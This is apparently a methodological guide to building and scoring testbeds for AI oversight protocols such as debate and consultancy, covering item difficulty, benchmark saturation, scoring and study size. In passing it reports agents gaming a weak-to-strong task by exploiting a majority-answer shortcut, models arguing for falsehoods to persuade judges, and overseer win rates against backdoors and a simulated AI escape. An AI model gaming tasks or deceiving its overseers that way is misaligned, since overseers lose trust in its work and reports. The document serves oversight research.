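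Engels and colleagues also estimated how often overseers would win against a system 400 Elo points more capable, using a chain of intermediate models where that helped. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. These figures assume that the curves never flatten. The debate estimate is also barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, and this difference accounts for most of debate's apparent lead.

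A builder can look for plateaus by running the protocol with the intended judge, a weaker judge and a stronger one. If all three score near 50%, the items or the arguments are probably too hard for them. If all three score close to the informed judge, scores have too little room to rise for the testbed to compare protocols. A clear rise from the weakest judge to the strongest suggests the intended judge is in the useful range.

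### How fast the room disappears

A testbed that leaves plenty of room for scores to rise today may not do so next year. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has achieved. If the top scores are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call the benchmark stagnated, and better models may make it useful again.

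They measured saturation with an index based on the scores of the best five models:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the scores are too close together to tell the models apart. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Newer benchmarks were only slightly less likely to be saturated than old ones. Of those released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

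The study by Akhtar and colleagues is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated, because the count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root in that calculation. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their method treats it as having about 32 questions and gives a saturation index of 0.93, which is very high. Using all 1,000 questions gives 0.09, which is low. The ranking of benchmarks changed little when they varied this choice, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category when they used the full number of questions.

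Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

Debate researchers have already run into the shortage. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with checkable answers, they found that most available benchmarks were either saturated or had unreliable labels, so they used the hardest ones they could find.

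AI agents can now push scores on a testbed close to the maximum in days, long before the underlying problem is solved. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap between them and checked that the weaker one did better than chance. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing training methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Nine copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on Anthropic's production system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. On the mathematics dataset, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, and used this instead of solving the intended task.

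*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a simple model of the process. An item separates models best when its difficulty is close to the current limit of their ability, and less well if they have seen it or developers have optimized for it. As models improve, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones, which only a few experts can write. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the cost of such items rises ever faster with difficulty. The assumption is plausible, though, and it suggests writing spare items before the first set runs out.

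### A plan for choosing and replacing items

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. The plan below does this for a testbed of 200 two-option items. Its thresholds are illustrative, and builders should adjust them to the size of the pilot and the help judges will get.

1. **Check that the items are answerable.** Keep only items that at least 90% of informed judges get right and whose keys have passed expert review.
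2. **Choose a spread of difficulty.** Estimate each item's unaided accuracy with a model that allows for luck, then fill the quotas in the table below.
3. **Set aside anchors.** Choose about 20 of the 200 items, from all levels of difficulty, to link future panels of judges to the first one. Keep them offline and have every new panel answer them unaided.
4. **Build a reserve.** Prepare at least 100 harder items and don't use them in any experiment until they are needed.
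5. **Write down the retirement rule.** Retire an item when at least 18 of 20 new unaided judges get it right in each of two successive panels. Replace it with one from the reserve.

| Estimated unaided accuracy | Share of items | What the items are for |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 20% | Showing whether a protocol corrects mistaken beliefs |
| 45% to 60% | 40% | Giving a helpful protocol the most room |
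| 60% to 75% | 25% | Detecting modest help |
| 75% to 90% | 15% | Showing whether a protocol talks judges out of right answers |

With this mix, unaided judges would average about 58%, which leaves 35 points of room if informed judges score 93%. A new judge 1 logit stronger would average about 78% without help, leaving only 15 points. Steps of that size are common. The versions of GPT-3.5 that Truong and colleagues tested on a safety benchmark differed by as much as 1.6 logits. One model update could therefore use up more than half of the room, so the reserve has to exist from the start.

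The builder can't use the current judge to measure how hard the reserve items are. If judges guess on two-option items that are too hard, they score about 50% whether an item is slightly or far beyond them. The builder should pilot the reserve with stronger models or more expert people, and use the anchors to put the results on the same scale.

The retirement rule requires two panels because a single good result may be luck. If an item's true accuracy is 80%, one panel of 20 has about a 21% chance of giving 18 or more right answers, but the chance that two panels both do so is only 4%. The rule should use only unaided results, because retiring items on which a protocol did badly or unusually well would change the comparison the rule is supposed to support. All protocols should also switch to the new set at the same time.

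Anchors wear out too. Replacing a few at a time, and using the old and new ones together for at least one panel, keeps new results comparable with earlier ones. The builder should also retire the whole set for a given judge when the gap between unaided and informed accuracy gets too small, say below 20 points. This may be good news, because if the items were sound and nobody had leaked them, the judge no longer needs help with that kind of question.

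### Are hard items unrepresentative?

Most of what a supervisor checks in ordinary work may be easy, so accuracy on a testbed of selected hard items is a poor predictor of accuracy on the job. Relying on it can even lead to the wrong decision about whether to use a protocol. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 25 points on hard questions but lowers it by 3 points on easy ones, because judges sometimes abandon an obvious answer after hearing a clever argument. If a tenth of the real questions are hard, the overall change is 0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 3, or a loss of 0.2 points, even though a testbed with only hard items would show a gain of 25 points.

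A random sample of ordinary work would also be a poor testbed, because it would contain too few hard items. If unaided judges get 95% of the items right, a study with 200 items has only about ten on which help could improve their answers. Those ten may be the cases the protocol is meant for, but they are too few to support a reliable conclusion. Including more hard items gives the study a chance to measure the effect where help is needed.

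The builder can get most of the benefits of both by recording how the items were chosen. If the bank was a fair sample of real work, the builder knows what share of that work falls into each band of difficulty. Reporting the protocol's effect for each band lets a developer weight the results by the mix of questions in their own work, as in the calculation above. The bands must include easy items, because otherwise the developer will have no result to weight for easy questions.

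Weighting can't correct for a change in the kind of question. The selected items may be hard because of trick wording or an unusually tempting distractor, while real questions are hard because the evidence is long or technical. To check for this, the builder can set aside a random sample from the bank before selecting anything and run the protocol on it as well. If the protocol helps on the selected hard items but not on equally hard ones from the random sample, the selection has probably favored a type of difficulty that the protocol fixes. The random sample will contain few hard items, so this check can detect only a large difference.

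Selecting items that one judge model gets wrong can also make a testbed too specific to that model. The items may reflect its blind spots, and another judge may find them easy. Piloting with several judges of similar ability, and keeping the items that most of them find hard, makes the testbed more likely to be useful for future judges.

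## Choosing the score and the size of the study

Once the items are ready, the builder has to choose a score, then work out how many items, judges and verdicts are needed to measure it well enough. The builder should make both choices before the main experiment, because two reasonable scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a protocol helped.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy works well as a score when a judge picks between two options and the correct answer appears equally often in each position. It is a poor measure when the judge accepts or rejects the work of a model that is usually right, because a judge who accepts everything is then as accurate as the model.

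Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this when they let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their accuracy mostly reflected how often the consultant was right. When a debater defended its own choice against an opponent, judges did slightly worse than with the consultant if that choice was correct, but much better if it was wrong. If the model is right often enough, average accuracy will be higher with consultancy, even though consultancy doesn't help the judge reject the model's wrong answers.

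Macro-F1 penalizes such deference by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

When the judge is scored on finding correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution it accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one it accepts, and a miss is a correct one it rejects. When it is scored on finding wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution it rejects, a false alarm is a correct one it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one it accepts. In this invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct.

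| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Checks, with mistakes | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 0.69 |

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct solutions varied between their pairs of models, and because consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer. The choice affected at least one of their conclusions. When they gave their weakest judge a second consultant, macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003), while accuracy fell by 2.4 points (p = 0.087).

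Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions. A judge who flips a coin gets 0.50 if half the solutions are correct and 0.40 if 90% are, so comparing scores across sets with different mixes can mislead. Macro-F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to accept a wrong solution than to reject a correct one, because in training the first rewards flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward. A builder should publish both error rates next to the macro-F1.

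### How much it pays to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for a protocol meant to train honest models. In training, what matters is whether a model earns more by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. When the difference is zero, an agent gains as much by lying as by telling the truth, and when it is negative, the agent gains more by lying.

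Accuracy under consultancy, by contrast, depends on how often the consultant lies. With the probabilities above, the judge assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after an honest consultancy and 0.4 after a dishonest one. The average is 0.60 if the consultant lies half the time and 0.76 if it lies one time in ten. The judge is no better at resisting lies in the second case, and the agent score difference is 0.29 in both.

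When two copies of a model debate by speaking at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever side we call the agent. The measure then contains the same information as the judge's probability, so it is mainly useful for comparing debate with one-sided protocols.

In their calculator experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant that stays finite when a judge is completely certain. It simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false) and ranges from −2 to 2.

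| Protocol | Agent score difference | p_true − p_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, even though the judge could ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation lets the consultant manipulate the judge. That may be right, but the instructions also differed. Only the consultants' prompt said that their arguments didn't have to be correct. Debate's lead over the judge alone is much less certain. The gap between p_true and p_false is only six to nine points wider after a debate. That result comes from 100 questions and has no error bars, and the researchers call for testing on more questions.

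The measure also assumes that models can simulate lying. The agents argued for wrong answers because they were prompted to, and a model that had learned to lie for reward might do it better. An agent that concedes or argues half-heartedly makes the advantage of honesty look larger than it is. Averages can also hide rare failures. If the difference is 1.5 on 95 items and −1.5 on the other five, the average is 1.35, close to the averages for the debates in the table, yet an agent would score higher by lying on those five items. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of vulnerable code may cause serious harm.

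Accuracy is a sensible main score for most debate testbeds with two-option items because it is easy to interpret and lets researchers calculate the share of the gap recovered. Macro-F1 and the two error rates are better if the judge accepts or rejects a model's own work. The agent score difference requires running each item twice, once for each side, which is worthwhile when one of the protocols has a single advocate.

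### The interval around one score

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. If a judge gets 75% of 128 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 128) = 3.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.5 points, either side of the estimate, so the judge's accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 67.5% to 82.5%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many questions.

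NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because another set might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Testbed builders nearly always care about the wider population, since nobody will need oversight on the testbed's own questions.

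The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If five of them concern the same story, a judge who misunderstands the story may get all five wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction that adds the correlations within each group of related questions. The corrected standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. A builder can apply the correction with *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole groups of questions, or avoid the problem by using one question per story.

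### The same items under both protocols

Researchers usually want to compare two protocols, and they can measure the difference more precisely by running both on the same items. In an invented example, judges assess each of 128 items both after a debate and after a consultancy.

| | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 75 | 21 |
| Wrong after debate | 8 | 24 |

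Judges are right 75% of the time after debate and 65% after consultancy. If each protocol had used its own 128 items, the interval around this 10-point difference would be 11 points either way, so there might be no difference at all. With shared items, the 99 on which the protocols agree cancel out, and the standard error of the difference is

√[((21 + 8) / 128 − (13 / 128)²) / 128] = 4.1 points

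Pairing shrinks the interval to 8 points either way, which puts the true difference between 2 and 18 points. It does so because items that are hard under one protocol are mostly hard under the other. It also prevents one protocol from being tested on an easier set of items. Pairing requires no extra work with model judges, but with human judges, each item needs a different judge under each protocol, and each judge should work under both protocols.

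Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, so Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new samples of problems from their set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between protocols on each. The spread of those differences gave the interval.

The number of items needed to detect a difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

items = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one item / (difference to detect)²

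The figures below assume the same pattern of agreement as in the example.

| True difference | Shared items | Separate items, for each protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 75 | 145 |
| 10 points | 170 | 330 |
| 5 points | 680 | 1,300 |
| 3 points | 1,900 | 3,600 |

A study with 128 shared items can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Elasky and colleagues' study used 976 programming problems, which were enough to detect differences of 3 to 5 points in macro-F1.

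In Miller's best-known example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. This is fewer than in the table because the example scores each question by the model's probability of answering correctly, which removes the random variation in individual answers. The example states a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores but mistakenly uses a variance that fits a correlation of one third. At 0.5, the study would need about 727 questions.

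A builder without pilot data can estimate the variance of the paired difference using a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, this variance was usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. For an accuracy of 75%, that gives 0.19, compared with 0.22 in the example. The rule comes from models answering questions, so a pilot with the actual protocols is better.

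### Many verdicts on few items

Extra verdicts on the same items are cheaper than new items. Collecting them removes the luck in individual verdicts, but it can't show how judges would do on other items. Suppose average accuracy is 75% and the items' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each row below has 1,000 verdicts.

| Items | Verdicts per item | Interval if all verdicts were independent | Correct interval |
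|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.7 points | ±2.7 points |
| 125 | 8 | ±2.7 points | ±4.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | ±2.7 points | ±9.1 points |

With 20 items, even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave an interval of almost 9 points either way.

Repetition is more useful in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between items cancels out. In Wang's example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But if a protocol helps on some items and hurts on others, that variation remains no matter how often judges repeat the items.

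A pilot that repeats each question a few times shows whether scores vary more between questions or between repeats of the same question. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. Questions about logical validity were more alike in difficulty, but models answered them less consistently. Adding questions would therefore help most for the table problems, while adding repeats would help most for the logic questions.

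Making a model judge always give its most likely answer is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller shows that it can turn small differences between items into large ones. For example, a judge that was right 55% of the time on an item will now always get it right. If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, the builder can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as the score.

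### More items or more judges

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, deals with several sources of variation at once. Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory splits it among items, judges and their interactions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in a study of human and model graders. If the same judges assess the same items under every protocol, the error in a protocol's average score is

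error variance = (protocol-by-item variance / items) + (protocol-by-judge variance / judges) + (remaining variance / (items × judges))

The comparison depends on whether a protocol suits some items or judges better than others, not on whether an item is hard or a judge is strong under every protocol.

Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.002 and 0.15. A protocol-by-judge variance of 0.002 means that a protocol's effect on a particular judge typically differs from its average effect by about 4.5 points. The smallest significant difference between two protocols is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

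| Items | Judges | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 12 points |
| 32 | 4 | 15 points |
| 128 | 4 | 9 points |

For a conclusion about judges in general, studying four judges on 128 items is better than studying one judge on any number of items. A developer who will use one particular model as the judge can study that model alone, because differences between judges are then not a source of error.

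In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured these effects in 350,000 judgments by models grading other models' open-ended answers, to find how many items and judges it takes to tell the graded models apart reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the graded models. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, two judges grading 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, while one judge needed 77 items to reach the same level. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items, but three judges needed only 30.

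These numbers depend heavily on the instructions and the panel. They were obtained with MT-Bench's own grading instructions. With a generic grading scale, reaching 0.80 on the same material took 18 judges instead of three. When judges compared two answers instead of grading one, one judge was enough, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

A debate testbed meant to support general claims needs several judges, because the protocol's effect has differed a lot between judges in debate experiments. In Elasky and colleagues' study, debate added 14 points for one judge and nothing for another. Anand's study doesn't establish that one judge is enough, even though a verdict on two options resembles a comparison more than a grade, because it varied the models under assessment, not the protocol.

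The judges should also come from different developers. Five open-weight judges in Anand's study disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them. Running the same model through another provider added almost no independent information. Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially exact copies, because the service had stored the first response and returned it each time. A builder who misses this will conclude that the judge is perfectly consistent.

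The prompt is another source of variation, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes it in the same kind of analysis. Leaving out such sources makes results look more precise than they are. In Anand's data, resampling only the items gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

### Reliability figures that say little about the judge

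A reliability figure can also depend more on the material than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The researcher had constructed the answers, so he knew the correct verdicts and could calculate each statistic for a judge that makes no mistakes. In this example, an answer passes if it satisfies at least five points.

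| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20, a common measure of a test's internal consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.93 | 1.00 |

By the first three statistics, Haiku is at least as good as a perfect judge. The statistics are sound, but they measure other things. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, for example, estimates whether an answer's pass or fail would stay the same with a different selection of checklist points. KR-20 depends strongly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the spread in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

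A builder who reports a reliability figure should therefore also calculate it for the correct verdicts. Anand's reliability figure has a similar limitation. It falls when the systems being compared are nearly equal, however precise the measurements are. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest detectable difference, which doesn't have this problem.

High reliability doesn't make verdicts correct, either. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

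### Checks before release

Before releasing a testbed, the builder should run it on cases where the result is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks of this kind from an earlier study, a comparison with no true difference and one with a known difference. In an oversight testbed, the known difference is between the informed and the unaided judge. If the informed judge doesn't clearly win, the builder can't use the testbed to show that a protocol helps. The builder can create a comparison with no true difference by running one protocol twice with new transcripts and analyzing the two runs as if they were different protocols. About one in 20 of these comparisons should be significant by chance. If many more are, the intervals are too narrow.

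The main result should also hold up under other reasonable choices:

- **Difficulty bands.** The builder compares the protocols separately on easy and hard items, using difficulty estimates from the pilot. Writers' labels are a poor substitute: NIST found that they were only weakly related to how hard GPQA Diamond questions were for 22 models.
- **Distractor rules.** About 50 items get a second version, with a distractor chosen by a different rule, and new judges assess both versions under each protocol.
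- **Judge panels.** The builder repeats the comparison with judges from another model family, or with people if the claim is about people.

Each of these subsets is too small to give a significant result on its own. With 40 items in a band, the interval around a difference is about 14 points either way, so if the gain is 10 points overall and 2 points in one band, the gap may be only noise. The builder should test whether the bands differ from each other, and treat a clear reversal in any band as a reason to collect more items.

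The builder should write down the analysis before seeing any results from the main experiment. The plan should name the main score and comparison, the number of items and judges, the prompts, and the subsets to examine. It should also cover these less obvious decisions:

- **Missing verdicts.** Haiku's output was unreadable for 30 of the original 210 answers. Counting all of those as errors would raise its error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on problems that had valid results under all of them.
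- **Several comparisons.** Testing five protocols against a baseline gives chance five opportunities to produce a significant result. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 5, the next below 0.05 / 4, and so on. It should cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they leave out of the paper.
- **What counts as no effect.** A result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. The builder can set a margin in advance and report no meaningful effect only if the whole interval falls inside it. With a margin of 4 points, both of Elasky and colleagues' null results would qualify. With 3 points, neither would.

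Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those findings as exploratory.

### What to publish for each item

Other researchers need data on individual items to check or reuse a testbed. Each item should come with the features recorded before the experiment, such as the type of difficulty, and with the following data.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent ID, version number, source, subject, and the story or text it shares with other items |
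| Options | The key, the distractor, the rule that selected it, and the rejected candidates with their pilot results |
| Key review | Each expert's blind answer, any dispute, and any repair |
| Cue tests | Results with the question or source text hidden, and whether the item is online |
| Reference accuracies | Unaided judge, informed judge and helper, with the number of answers behind each |
| Difficulty | The estimate, its standard error, and the panel it came from |
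| Verdicts | Every verdict and confidence rating, with the judge, exact model version, date, prompt, protocol, speaking order and transcript |

The individual verdicts are the most valuable part because, unlike averages, they let another team calculate a different score, pair the items, correct for items that share a story, or drop an item whose answer key turns out to be wrong.

Future models may train on any items that are published. A reasonable compromise is to publish the full record for most items, but keep the anchors and the reserve offline and release only their IDs and statistics. Transcripts need the same care, since a debate about a withheld item usually reveals both the question and the answer.
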